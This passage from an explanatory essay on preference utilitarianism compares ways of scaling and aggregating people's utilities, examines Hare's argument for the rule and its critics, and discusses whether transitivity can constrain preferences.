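| Equal variance | One colour each, and z | 1.95 | 2.12 | y |
| Equal variance | Two colours each, and z | 2.18 | 2.04 | x |

In the last row, Ann's utilities for the five options are 1, 1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.367. Her gain of 0.4 from having x rather than y therefore counts as 0.4/0.367, or about 1.09. With only one colour of each, her standard deviation was 0.411 and the same gain counted as 0.97. Adding colours makes z a smaller part of the list, so it does less to spread out her utilities.

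Someone who favours equal variance could count the two colours of x as one option. But then she has to decide which options are really the same, or more generally how much each option should contribute to the variance, a decision the 0–1 scale doesn't require.

Equal variance also violates Dhillon and Mertens's condition, independence of redundant alternatives. When Ann's utility for the library fell from 0.5 to 0.3 in the village, the standard deviation of her four utilities fell from 0.415 to 0.409, while Bob's stayed at 0.415. Equal variance would then give her preference for the park over the pool slightly more weight than his opposite preference, turning their tie into a win for the park. Anyone who accepts the condition therefore has a reason to reject equal variance, though someone who thinks an equal say should take account of all the options has a reason to reject the condition instead.

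### Ignoring dominated options

Gonczarowski and Segev keep the 0–1 method but change what scores 0. An option or lottery is dominated if another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. The undominated options and lotteries form the Pareto frontier. For each person, Gonczarowski and Segev assign 1 to the option or lottery on the frontier that is best for that person and 0 to the one that is worst. They then average each option's scores across people and define its inefficiency as the gap between its average and the highest average available.

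If Ann and Bea again value y at 0.8, z is dominated and the frontier consists of x, y and the lotteries between them. Ann and Bea's worst option on the frontier is y, so it now scores 0. For them, the difference between x and y rises from 0.2 to 1, so all their differences are multiplied by 5.

| Option | Ann | Bea | Cal | Average | Inefficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
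| y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| z | −4 | −4 | 0 | −8/3 | 10/3 |

Option x now wins whether or not z is on the list. The sizes of the numbers also matter. On this measure z is ten times as inefficient as y, so society should be indifferent between getting y for certain and a lottery with a 1/10 chance of z and a 9/10 chance of x.

Gonczarowski and Segev derive their measure from six axioms, which fix it completely except for the unit:

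- If everyone finds one option at least as good as another, it is no more inefficient, and if someone also strictly prefers it, it is less inefficient.
- Swapping people's preferences makes no difference.
- The inefficiency of a lottery is the expected inefficiency of its prizes.
- At least one option always has an inefficiency of zero.
- Making several separate copies of a society, all in the same situation, doesn't change the difference in inefficiency between two options.
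- Removing options doesn't change the differences in inefficiency between those that remain, as long as everyone's best option and everyone's worst undominated option are as good for them as before.

The last axiom determines the scale. If we replace "worst undominated option" with "worst option", the same argument gives the 0–1 scale of relative utilitarianism. Gonczarowski and Segev don't claim that their axioms are the best, and both versions use only people's vNM preferences. The choice between the two scales therefore depends on whether an option that everyone would reject should affect how we measure people's gains from the other options. The example of Ann, Bea and Cal suggests that it shouldn't.

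But the Pareto frontier can change abruptly. Suppose Cal's utilities become 1 for y, 0.99 for z and 0 for x. Everyone still prefers y to z, so z is dominated and x wins as before. If Cal's utilities for y and z then swap, z becomes his favourite and joins the frontier. Ann's and Bea's scores for y go back up to 0.8, so the total for y becomes 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.99 = 2.59, which beats x's total of 2. This tiny change in Cal's preferences has moved y ahead of x, even though he now likes y slightly less.

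The measure also violates separability. Suppose Cal's preferences are as they were at first and Bea, not Cal, comes to like z best. Ann's worst undominated option is then z instead of y, so we no longer multiply her utilities by 5. Her gains now count for a fifth as much against Cal's as before, although neither Ann's nor Cal's preferences have changed. Relative utilitarianism avoids this result, but it lets a dominated option affect the ranking.

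The measure may be most useful for comparing procedures. Many universities allocate rooms by letting students choose in a random order. Gonczarowski and Segev show that the average loss under this procedure never exceeds about 0.69 per person, on a scale where 1 is the difference between each person's best and worst undominated outcomes. They also show that no other procedure that uses only people's rankings can reduce the worst-case loss by more than about 28 per cent. These results cover every set of preferences students might have over the rooms, so a theorist can prove them without knowing what any student wants.

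### People with different beliefs

The lotteries so far have had known probabilities, but in real decisions people often disagree about what will happen as well as about what they want. Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that if both kinds of disagreement are possible and society must follow every unanimous preference, society's preferences have to match those of a single person.

Following unanimous preferences is less attractive when people agree for incompatible reasons. The following story uses the numbers from an example in Brandl (2020), *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*. Two heirs can share a house or let a race between two horses decide who gets all of it. Each heir is 90 per cent sure that their own horse will win. Getting the whole house is worth 1 to each heir and losing it is worth 0, while sharing is worth 0.9 to the first heir and 0.8 to the second. The race has an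 expected utility of 0.9 for both, so the first heir is indifferent and the second prefers the race.

They can't both be right about the horses. If they agreed that the first horse's chance was anywhere between 20 and 90 per cent, both would prefer to share. Brandl therefore requires society to respect people's preferences only where differences in belief play no part. He adds a version of independence of redundant alternatives, anonymity, continuity and two weaker conditions, one of which prevents any person from imposing their beliefs on society. With at least three people and four outcomes, the only rule that satisfies these conditions gives society the belief π and the utility function u, where

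π = (π₁ + … + πₙ)/n and u = u₁ + … + uₙ.

Here πᵢ is person i's probability for each event, and uᵢ is their utility on the 0–1 scale. The average excludes people who are indifferent between everything. The result doesn't cover profiles in which all utility functions are either identical or exactly opposed. If everyone has the same beliefs, the rule reduces to relative utilitarianism.

The formula gives each horse an even chance when applied to the heirs. The house is worth a total of 1 whoever wins it, so the race has an expected total of 1. Sharing is worth 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, so society prefers sharing.

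Averaging works well here because neither heir seems to know more than the other. But anonymity requires treating a meteorologist the same as someone who has guessed about the weather. A theorist who bases welfare on informed preferences would want to correct people's beliefs before averaging them, and the formula includes no way to do that.

### Mild and intense preferences

Suppose Ann, Bea and Cal are choosing between two restaurants. Ann and Bea slightly prefer the first, and Cal is so allergic to its food that he would end up in hospital. If these are the only two options, each preference counts as 1 and the first restaurant wins.

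Adding much worse possibilities for everyone to the set of options helps, because Ann's and Bea's preferences might then each count as 0.01 and Cal's as 0.3. Relative utilitarianism can therefore reflect how much each preference matters compared with the same person's other preferences. But it can't show that one person's whole range of preferences matters more than another's, because it scales every range to a length of 1.

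Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, defend this as an ethical choice. They measure how strongly someone prefers one lottery to another by the difference between their 0–1 utilities. Their main axiom requires society to be indifferent between two lotteries when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. Together with Harsanyi's conditions and some variety in people's preferences, this axiom gives everyone equal weight, even if we consider only one profile of preferences. Mongin had claimed that equal weights required conditions linking different profiles.

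The derivation is simple because its main axiom already contains the 0–1 scale. Karni and Weymark acknowledge this and call their use of the scale a normative judgement, since it means treating people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being. They cite the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that the assumption of equal capacity for satisfaction rests on ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration. Assuming equal capacity is reasonable for a government that can't measure such capacities and doesn't want to favour citizens who claim to feel things more deeply. It is harder to accept if we know that one person is suffering far more than another.

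*Individual and Social Welfare* objects to any theory of welfare that leaves out such experiences. A preference theorist can answer that people's preferences already reflect how much they care about their feelings. But Cal's preferences show only how much he cares about pain compared with other things in his own life, so they don't help us compare his pain with Ann's.

In 1995, Daniel Hausman used the problem to argue against preference theories. He argued that if being well off just means having your preferences satisfied, then everyone who gets their top-ranked option is equally well off, and everyone who gets their bottom-ranked option is equally badly off. On this view, he argued, the only defensible way to compare people is by how far up their own rankings they are, as the 0–1 scale does. Hausman thought these comparisons were unacceptable as comparisons of well-being, so he concluded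 that well-being isn't the satisfaction of preferences.

Hausman's argument still holds against the reply that equal variance also compares people using only their preferences, because equal variance isn't a convincing measure of how well those preferences are satisfied. In the original example with x, y and z, Ann's favourite, x, is 0.93 standard deviations above her average, while Cal's favourite, y, is 1.41 above his. It would be odd to say that Cal's preferences are better satisfied by y than Ann's are by x, since neither could have done better. Equal variance may still be a good way to share out influence. Gonczarowski and Segev's scale is a more serious rival because it gives everyone the same score for their favourite. Yet it gives Ann 0 for y, although z would be much worse for her, which is also strange for a measure of preference satisfaction.

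Karni and Weymark's position suggests a better reply. A preference theorist can agree that the 0–1 scale doesn't measure how well off people are, but still use it because it treats them impartially. Her reason for counting Ann's and Cal's ranges equally is then a principle of fairness, which she would need even if she knew everything about their preferences.

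## What justifies the rule, if preferences do not?

A principle of fairness needs its own justification. If that justification comes from a view about what is good for people, the theory no longer rests on preferences alone. The philosopher Richard Hare thought logic could justify the rule instead. He argued that anyone who makes moral judgements, thinks clearly and knows the facts must arrive at preference utilitarianism. He assumed nothing about what people want, so if his argument works, a theorist could establish the rule by studying moral language and leave others to find out people's preferences.

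### Hare's argument

Hare relied on two properties he found in moral judgements. They are prescriptive, because someone who sincerely agrees that she ought to do something wants to do it, and intends to if she can. They are also universalisable, so a judgement about one situation commits her to the same judgement about every situation exactly like it, whichever position she occupies in it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* describes an example Hare gave in 1963. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put debtors in prison. B can simply decide to imprison A. But if he says that he *ought* to, he must also accept that C ought to imprison him, which he is unlikely to want. Even if B had no debts, he would have to accept being imprisoned in the imaginary case where he is in A's position.

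Hare gave the fullest version of the argument in *Moral Thinking* (1981). Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, explains it with the example of a teacher who would like to cycle to the office on a sunny day. Two students, John and Mary, are waiting there and would rather he drove. Suppose we can measure all three preferences on a common scale, which Hare took more or less for granted. The teacher's preference for cycling has a strength of +4, and John's and Mary's preferences against it are −3 and −2.

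1. To judge that he ought to cycle, the teacher has to prescribe cycling for the actual situation and for two imaginary ones, in which he is in John's position or in Mary's.
2. Being in John's position includes having John's character and desires. The teacher realises that he would then have a preference of −3, and that in Mary's position he would have one of −2.
3. Realising this gives him matching preferences now, of −3 and −2, about what should happen to him in those imaginary situations.
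4. All three preferences are now his own, so he weighs them as he would weigh any conflicting desires of his. Since 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, he concludes that he ought to drive.

John's and Mary's preferences enter the argument only at step 2. With less impatient students, the teacher would go through the same steps and might end up cycling. In an essay reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), Hare compared his method with Rawls's "veil of ignorance" about one's own position and claimed to achieve the same impartiality "by purely formal means".

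### Does knowing a preference mean sharing it?

Allan Gibbard called the principle behind step 3 Conditional Reflection. Under this principle, if I fully know what I would prefer in a hypothetical case, I must now have a preference about that case with the same direction and strength. Hare thought this was true because of what "I" means. In his view, to think of the person in the imaginary situation as *me* is already to want that person's preferences satisfied. The principle is plausible for suffering, since someone who vividly imagines being mistreated and hating it will normally want it not to happen to her.

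The principle is less plausible for sadism. If I were a sadist, I would want to cause pain, but knowing that doesn't make me want my sadistic self to succeed. Rabinowicz concludes that the principle needs some qualification, and that rationality may require it of people who trust their own judgement in other circumstances. But if we make an exception for corrupt preferences, we need to know which preferences are corrupt, and we can't learn that from the meaning of "I".

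A well-known argument supports a similar principle about beliefs. Bas van Fraassen showed in 1984 that a bookmaker could offer anyone who violates the principle a set of bets that she would accept and be certain to lose money on. The argument only works if she thinks the hypothetical situation has some chance of being real. The teacher has no chance of turning out to be John, so Hare can't use this argument.

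The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another difficulty. If imagining myself as Napoleon meant fully adopting his preferences, including his wish to win at Waterloo, I couldn't want him to lose, and so I couldn't prescribe that all men like him should lose. Hare needs a weaker kind of identification, in which I give Napoleon's preferences exactly as much weight as everyone else's. It is unclear how the meanings of "ought" and "I" could establish that this is the right kind of identification.

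### Three preferences about three situations

G. F. Schueler (1984) and Ingmar Persson (1989) found a gap in step 4. The teacher's three preferences concern different situations, one real and two imaginary. If he cycles today, he satisfies his preference about the real situation without frustrating either of the others, so he has no conflict to resolve.

Hare suggested taking one preference, extending it to the other situations, and checking whether it is outweighed there. This works if only John is waiting, because the teacher's +4 for cycling outweighs John's −3. But if Mary is waiting too, the teacher's preference is compared with John's −3 and Mary's −2 separately. It outweighs each of them, so by this method he should cycle, even though their combined −5 outweighs his +4.

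Persson proposed that the teacher pretend not to know which of the three situations is real and treat them as equally likely, much as Harsanyi's impartial observer does. Hare didn't adopt this solution, because he wanted moral reasoning to involve no pretence. In 1996 Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg suggested another. The teacher has to replace his preferences (+4, −3, −2) with a uniform set (x, x, x), and he should change them as little as possible. If we measure the change by ordinary Euclidean distance, he has to minimise

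(4 − x)² + (−3 − x)² + (−2 − x)².

This is smallest when x is the average, −1/3, so he drives.

The result depends on how we measure change. We could add the sizes of the three differences without squaring them, which Rabinowicz calls city-block distance, or consider only the largest difference. Both methods treat the three situations impartially. The table applies all three measures to the original case and to one in which each student's preference against cycling has a strength of only 1.

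| Measure of change | Best value of x | Preferences +4, −3, −2 | Preferences +4, −1, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | average | −1/3: drive | +2/3: cycle |
| City-block distance | middle value | −2: drive | −1: drive |
| Largest difference | midpoint of the extremes | +½: cycle | +1½: cycle |

With three people, none of them indifferent, the middle value is always on the side of the majority, so city-block distance gives the same verdicts as majority rule. Euclidean distance gives the same verdicts as preference utilitarianism. Hare's two properties don't favour either measure, even if we add Conditional Reflection and the requirement of minimal change. Rabinowicz was also puzzled that Euclidean distance gives extra weight to large differences. That looks like a concern for fairness between people, which utilitarians don't usually share.

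Daniel Elstein suggested a repair that needs no measure of distance. The teacher turns each of his three preferences into a universal "ought" that other considerations can outweigh, and then adds them up, which gives −1 in every situation. Rabinowicz considers this closer to Hare's thinking, but he doesn't know what would justify universalising each preference separately.

Zeno Vendler argued in 1988 that the gap doesn't exist, because when the teacher imagines being John, he is imagining the same situation from John's point of view, so his preferences do conflict. Hare replied that a world in which he was Napoleon would be a different world, though not in its universal properties. Rabinowicz thinks that Hare has a problem either way. If Vendler is right, step 3 fails, because Conditional Reflection expresses a person's concern for himself, and merely looking at things from John's point of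 view doesn't put the teacher himself in John's place. If Vendler is wrong, step 4 still needs a repair.

Even a repaired argument would have results that most people reject. In his 1963 version, Hare accepted that a fanatic could escape the argument by caring more about an ideal than about his own suffering. He later treated ideals as preferences, weighted by strength like any others. On that view, a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews ought to be satisfied if it were strong enough to outweigh all the suffering this would cause. Hare replied that no actual Nazi had such a strong desire, and that our moral intuitions, which are suited to ordinary cases, are a poor guide to fantastic ones. He therefore needed facts about preferences to defend the rule's results, although he had derived the rule without them.

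### What determines the function?

Broome asks a more general question in *Can There Be a Preference-Based Utilitarianism?* (2008). If what is good is a function of people's preferences, what determines which function it is? If we asked people which function they prefer, we would then need a way to combine their answers.

When resident 1 had 5 at stake and the other two had 1 each, majority rule favoured the pool and adding up gains favoured the park. If the residents had to choose between these two rules, and cared only about what the town builds, two of them would want majority rule and resident 1 would want to add up gains. Majority rule would win if we counted votes, but adding up gains would win if we added up gains, because resident 1 has more at stake than the others combined. A vote on how to choose between the rules would have the same two results. Even if all three residents wanted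 majority rule, that would justify it only if we assumed that unanimous preferences about rules determine which rule is right.

Broome concludes that a preference-based theory must rely on something other than preferences at some level. He says this does the theory little harm if the added consideration is of the right sort, but that adding "substantive claims that make good depend on something other than preferences" would seriously damage it.

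The requirement that swapping two people's preferences make no difference seems harmless, because it expresses no view about what is worth wanting. The claim that knowledge is good even for people who don't want it clearly conflicts with a preference-based theory. A rule that gave double weight to preferences for knowledge would be harder to classify. Under that rule, what is good would still depend only on people's preferences, but it is hard to see why anyone would accept the rule without believing that knowledge is especially valuable. To classify a rule, we therefore have to look at the reasons for it as well as its formula.

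Broome adds that Harsanyi's arguments inevitably contain elements that don't come from preferences. In his essay in the Sen and Williams collection, Harsanyi argues that we may assume people's basic psychological reactions are much the same, once we have allowed for differences in taste, education and so on. He calls this the similarity postulate and uses it to justify comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. He admits that nobody can test it directly, since we can't observe other people's feelings, but points out that we rely on the same postulate when we assume that other people are conscious at all. The postulate seems harmless in Broome's sense, because it concerns how people's minds work and doesn't rank the things they might want.

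### Which preferences count?

We can know how people rank the options without knowing which of their preferences deserve weight. Arrow compared a man's dislike of factory smoke ruining his grounds with his "extreme distaste for the existence of heathenism in Central Africa". In both cases he ranks one state of the world above another, and somebody else, the factory owner or the worshipper, ranks them in the opposite order. Arrow expected most Americans to count the first preference and ignore the second, but thought quite a few would do the reverse.

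Sen and Williams describe a Mr A who wants to read a book, but wants even more for Ms B not to read it. If only the strength of a desire matters, his desire about her reading counts for more than his desire about his own. Someone who finds this unacceptable might say that a thing has value only if somebody wants it, but that how valuable it is then depends on other considerations, such as rights. Sen and Williams point out the awkward consequence that something could be highly valuable while one person wants it very slightly, and then lose all its value when that person stops wanting it.

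Harsanyi excluded preferences that express sadism, envy, resentment or malice, because he thought that our obligations to other people are based on goodwill, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige us to help him hurt another. Hare thought that such preferences should count like any others. Suppose that twenty spectators would each gain 1 from watching a man suffer a loss of 10. The total is +10 if we include the spectators' gains and −10 if we don't. In reply to such cases, Hare argued that victims usually suffer more than sadists enjoy themselves, that sadists can often find other pleasures, and that permitting cruelty has terrible side effects. These empirical claims are reasonable, but Harsanyi's position doesn't depend on them.

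Harsanyi had a different problem because he also held that a person's own wants are the ultimate criterion of what is good for that person, which implies that the spectators do benefit. To disregard their benefit, he needed a moral view about which benefits we should support, and this looks like the kind of addition Broome considers damaging. Harsanyi acknowledged that he had no general test for which interests are legitimate. Excluding malice doesn't resolve Arrow's example either, since a missionary may oppose heathenism out of goodwill towards the heathens.

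A theorist also has to decide whose preferences belong in the profile. Hare's argument suggests that I have to consider any position in which I could have preferences, because "I" doesn't imply being human. He discussed imagining that he was a stove, but found this pointless because he couldn't care what happened to him if he became one.

Hare extended the argument to people who will exist only if we create them. Someone who is glad to exist approves of her parents' decision to have her, and by universalisability she must then approve, other things being equal, of creating other people like her. He therefore preferred to maximise total satisfaction, whereas Harsanyi's impartial observer maximises the average. The two agree if the population is fixed, but they can disagree if it isn't. Twenty people with a satisfaction of 5 each have a higher total than ten people with 8 each, 100 against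 80, but a lower average. A profile of preferences can't settle which population to choose, because somebody has to decide whose preferences the profile includes before writing it down.

### Actual or informed preferences?

When one resident learned that the pool would not be heated, the winning option changed from the pool to the park. Harsanyi and Hare would both have used the informed preference. Harsanyi also required that people reason as carefully as possible, in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Using such preferences seems to correct people's mistakes without imposing anyone else's values on them. Voorhoeve reports in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* that Richard Arneson described the good on such a view as "an empty basket" that each person's considered evaluations fill.

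According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that Hare's argument supports this correction. Suppose John wants the teacher to drive because he wrongly believes that the office closes at noon. To imagine being John, the teacher must also imagine having that belief, so he acquires the mistaken preference. People's own preferences might justify the correction, since many of us would want others to disregard preferences that we have only out of ignorance. But somebody who insists on making her own mistakes wouldn't agree, and we would have to decide whether her wish to be left alone outweighs what she would want if she knew more. The entry adds that it may be impossible to determine what a person would want with unlimited information, and that appealing to such preferences leaves a lot of room for paternalism.

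Correcting people's information may also not be enough. Sen and Williams mention someone who lacks the courage to desire freedom under a severely oppressive regime. She may know well what freedom is like. Harsanyi could say that a frightened person isn't in the right state of mind for rational choice. But then he needs an account of which states of mind are right, and it is tempting to choose those in which people want what we think is good for them.

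### The thing preferred or its satisfaction?

Preference utilitarians also disagree about what has value when someone gets what she wants. In *Value Based on Preferences* (Rabinowicz and Österberg 1996), Österberg defends the satisfaction interpretation, on which value lies in the fact that her preference is satisfied, while Rabinowicz defends the object interpretation, on which it lies in whatever she prefers.

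Suppose we want the rain forests to survive, even in a future where nobody cares about them. On the object interpretation, their survival would still be valuable in that future. On the satisfaction interpretation, it would be valuable only if it helped satisfy some other preference.

Their paper associates each interpretation with a different moral standpoint, according to McNaughton and Garrard's review (1996). A benevolent spectator stands back from his own concerns and wishes other people well, without necessarily wanting what they want. A participant imagines each person's point of view in turn, as the teacher does in Hare's argument, and comes to find attractive what they find attractive. The participant's standpoint leads naturally to the object interpretation.

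McNaughton and Garrard doubt that detachment leads to the satisfaction interpretation. If the spectator has stopped caring about rain forests, it is unclear why he should still care whether other people get what they want. They think this interpretation is better supported by the traditional utilitarian view that only welfare matters, together with the claim that welfare consists in having one's preferences satisfied.

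They argue that the object interpretation is then not utilitarian, because it implies that a world in which nobody has preferences could be valuable. Torbjörn Tännsjö likewise called it an objective list theory, combined with a preference-based account of where values come from. Rabinowicz and Österberg replied that there may be no sharp line between a theory of what is valuable and a theory of what makes it so. The two interpretations can have the same implications for every choice that leaves people's preferences unchanged, but many choices change those preferences.

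### When the choice changes the preferences

Suppose the town's three residents will come to love whatever the town builds.

| The town builds | Residents 1, 2 and 3 then prefer | Majority verdict by those preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Park | park, park, park | park |
| Pool | pool, pool, pool | pool |

Each option is unanimously best by the preferences it produces. The town has a complete rule and can predict everyone's preferences perfectly, but it still doesn't know what to build. The rule compares the park with the pool for one set of preferences at a time. To decide, the town has to compare having a park and loving parks with having a pool and loving pools, and neither row contains that comparison. On the 0–1 scale, everyone scores 1 in both cases, so the options tie. If the residents instead always came to want whatever they didn't have, they would regret either choice.

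The town could consult residents' current preferences. Voorhoeve examines this option using the example of Paul, a struggling artist who could go to business school and become a successful banker with a banker's values. Paul cares about both his circumstances and the kind of person he is. On a scale from the worst combination of the two to the best, he now rates life as a struggling artist at 0.8 and life as a successful banker at 0.3. But if he became a successful banker, he would rate that life at 1.

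If we judge each life by the preferences Paul would have in it, becoming a banker makes him better off, since 1 is more than 0.8. But this leaves out his present wish to remain someone who cares about art. If we judge both lives by his present preferences, becoming a banker makes him worse off. But if he became one anyway, we would have to say that turning him back into an artist would benefit him, although by then he would consider it a disaster.

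One compromise is to weight each set of preferences by how long the person holds it. If Paul spends thirty years as an artist and ten as a banker, evening classes in art appreciation might then improve his welfare while he is a banker, even though he sees no value in them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a similar oddity in Hare's theory. If duration counts, a long-held preference can prevail even after the person has replaced it with its opposite.

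Voorhoeve assumes that Paul's change of heart doesn't result from coercion or manipulation, either of which would be a reason to distrust his new preferences. He also points out that the problem arises when a person's values change, not when only her tastes do. A diner who cares only about pleasure can judge fish and steak by the pleasure they give her, before and after she comes to prefer steak. For changes of values, Voorhoeve suggests measuring welfare by a list of goods that people with different values recognise as important, such as health, leisure and success in their main endeavours. A preference theorist could accept this only by giving up her theory.

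If only the amount of preference satisfaction matters, the town could save its money by leaving the lot empty and persuading the residents to love it. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke asks what would be wrong with that. Changing someone's preferences sometimes seems right. If a teenager with a terrible voice longs to be a pop star, her parents may do best to interest her in painting.

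But Zinke also imagines a machine that deletes all our unsatisfied preferences and makes us strongly desire whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the machine makes us want it to be even. Most people would prefer that nobody interfere with their preferences like this, but the machine could avoid frustrating that preference by changing it first.

Zinke considers the rule that we should satisfy people's existing preferences if we can, and change them only if we can't. This rule lets the parents encourage painting and forbids using the machine on people whose preferences we could satisfy. But the natural reasons for it, such as respect for autonomy, have nothing to do with how much preference satisfaction there is, so she doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify it.

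Supporters of the object interpretation can reject the machine more easily, because it doesn't bring about any of the things that people wanted before they used it. But they still have to say which preferences determine what is valuable. If they include the preferences that residents will come to have, the town makes the park or the pool valuable by building it. If they count only preferences that exist before the choice, the town ignores what residents think of the park or the pool once they have it.

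## Do the logical properties of preference hold whatever people want?

A rule for welfare needs a ranking from each person, whether it counts votes or adds up utilities, and most rules require that ranking to be complete and transitive. These conditions concern the form of a ranking rather than its content, so a theorist could seemingly impose them on everybody before knowing what anyone prefers. David Hume wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. Broome, in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), discusses "moderate Humeans", who agree with Hume about single preferences but think that some combinations are irrational, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Their view suits a preference theorist because it lets her ask people to be consistent without telling them what to want.

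### The polite guest

Suppose a guest takes a small slice of cake when the only other choice is a medium one, but would take the medium one if there were also a large one. Her choices violate a condition Herman Chernoff proposed in 1954, which says that anyone who chooses an option must still choose it when other options are removed.

*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) describes a diner who breaks the condition in the same way. He chooses apple pie over brownies, but switches to brownies when he hears that crème caramel is also available. He might be confused, but the guest is not, because she thinks it rude to take the largest slice and always takes the second largest.

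Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Gekker (2002), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning and the Foundations of Rational Choice*, explains Sen's contrast between choices and statements. "A" and "not A" contradict each other whatever the speaker's purpose, but taking the small slice of cake from one plate and the medium slice from another is inconsistent only for someone with certain aims, such as getting as much as possible.

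In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but decides to stay at home when the acquaintance offers cocaine as well. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, distinguish this kind of case from the guest's. The person invited to tea always wants to avoid drug users, and she learns something about her host from the longer list of options. Walter Bossert suggested in 2000 that she really ranks consequences, such as having tea in a home with cocaine or in one without it. A theorist who uses informed preferences can deal with this case by supposing that the person invited knew about the cocaine from the start. But more information wouldn't change the guest's choices, because her standard of politeness depends on the other slices on the plate.

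We can make the guest's choices consistent by treating "the medium slice when it is the largest" and "the medium slice when a larger one remains" as different options. Bhattacharyya and colleagues develop a general method of this kind, but they argue that it does not refute Sen's point. We need to know that the guest cares about manners before we can tell which differences between plates the descriptions should include.

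### Maurice's holiday

Broome showed in his book *Weighing Goods* (1991) how far this method can go. His example is a man called Maurice, who makes three choices:

| Maurice can choose | He prefers | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Home | Sightseeing bores him. |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome | Mountaineering frightens him. |
| Home or mountaineering | Mountaineering | Staying at home would be cowardly. |

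Maurice doesn't consider it cowardly to choose Rome over mountaineering, because visiting Rome is a cultured thing to do. His preferences form a cycle, but his reasons make sense. He could say that there are really four options, because staying at home after turning down Rome differs from staying at home after turning down the mountains. His ranking from best to worst is then:

home (instead of Rome), Rome, mountaineering, home (instead of mountaineering).

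This ranking is transitive and explains all three choices. But we can do the same for anyone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, by splitting A into "A instead of B" and "A instead of C" and ranking the first at the top and the second at the bottom. Broome concluded that if there is no limit on how finely we may describe the options, transitivity doesn't rule out any pattern of choices.

Maurice ranks home (instead of Rome) above Rome and Rome above mountaineering, so transitivity still requires him to rank home (instead of Rome) above mountaineering. But he can never face that choice, because if the alternative is mountaineering, he isn't staying home instead of Rome. James Dreier argued in 1996 that Maurice can still imagine the comparison, and that his preferences are rational if he has the right preferences about such imaginary cases.

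Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, tests this reply with an investor called Herb. Herb cares only about his return, but he prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he has strong feelings about some pairings. For example, he hates buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen, but likes buying it when he could have Renault. He may well have all the imaginary preferences that Dreier requires, such as preferring Fiat (instead of Renault) to Volkswagen, but they don't make his choices look any more sensible.

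Broome's solution was to limit which differences count. We may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, we may describe outcomes as finely as we like, but require people to be indifferent between those that don't differ in such a way. Cowardice may justify preferring one way of staying at home to another, but the name of the share that Herb turned down doesn't justify a preference. Both versions require judging which preferences are rational in themselves, and a moderate Humean is committed to not making such judgements.

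The limit is also hard to set. Filipović changes the example so that Maurice, if he stayed at home, would watch a documentary about mountains. He would feel silly watching it after refusing to visit any, so he goes mountaineering. For Broome, whether this feeling justifies a preference depends on whether it affects how good the outcome is. A preference theorist can't use this test, because she wants to work out how good the outcome is from Maurice's preferences.

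She might decide that any difference Maurice cares about counts. He and Herb would then always have transitive rankings to put in the profile, so transitivity would no longer work as a test of anyone's preferences. Her rule for welfare may not need a test, but it does need the ranking, which she can't work out from the three choices.

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, imagines a woman called Mauricette who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to staying at home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome, because she would be homesick in Rome if she knew she could have stayed at home. In her case it makes sense to split Rome into two options and leave home as one.

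Now suppose an employer assigns each of them a holiday without offering an alternative. Maurice can't be a coward if he hasn't refused anything, and Mauricette won't be homesick if she couldn't have stayed at home.

| Person | Best assigned holiday | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maurice | Home | Rome | Mountaineering |
| Mauricette | Rome | Mountaineering | Home |

Staying at home is best for Maurice and worst for Mauricette, although both make the same choices between pairs of options. A theorist who knew only those choices, and that both people were consistent at some level of description, couldn't tell which holiday would be better for either of them.

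### Fixing the list of options

A modeller could avoid all this by fixing the list of options and not splitting them further. If the only options are Rome, home and mountaineering, Maurice's preferences are intransitive, and the axiom rules them out. Mamou defends a similar view of decision theory. In a textbook problem about betting on the colour of a ball, the only outcomes are the amounts of money people can win, on the assumption that they don't care about the colour for its own sake. Someone who does care has a different problem, with more outcomes. On this view, the theory is a guide to being consistent once people have a list that includes everything they care about, but not to drawing up that list.

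Mamou applies the point to an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a disease is expected to kill 600 people. When one programme will save 200 people for certain and another has a one-third chance of saving everyone, most people prefer the first. When the same programmes are described in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first and a one-third chance that nobody dies under the second, most people prefer the second. Calling these preferences inconsistent assumes that people care only about how many live and die, so that "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" are the same outcome to them.

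This defence keeps transitivity as a conditional requirement, so Maurice's preferences should be transitive if the list includes everything that matters to him. Whether it does depends on Maurice, and a modeller can't find out by fixing the list by convention. If she uses the convention to ignore cowardice, the cycle she then finds may result from her list rather than from a fault in his preferences. Filipović adds that Herb does care which share he turns down, so his preferences are also transitive once the list includes everything that matters to him. To exclude his feelings, Mamou would need a further theory of which concerns are legitimate.

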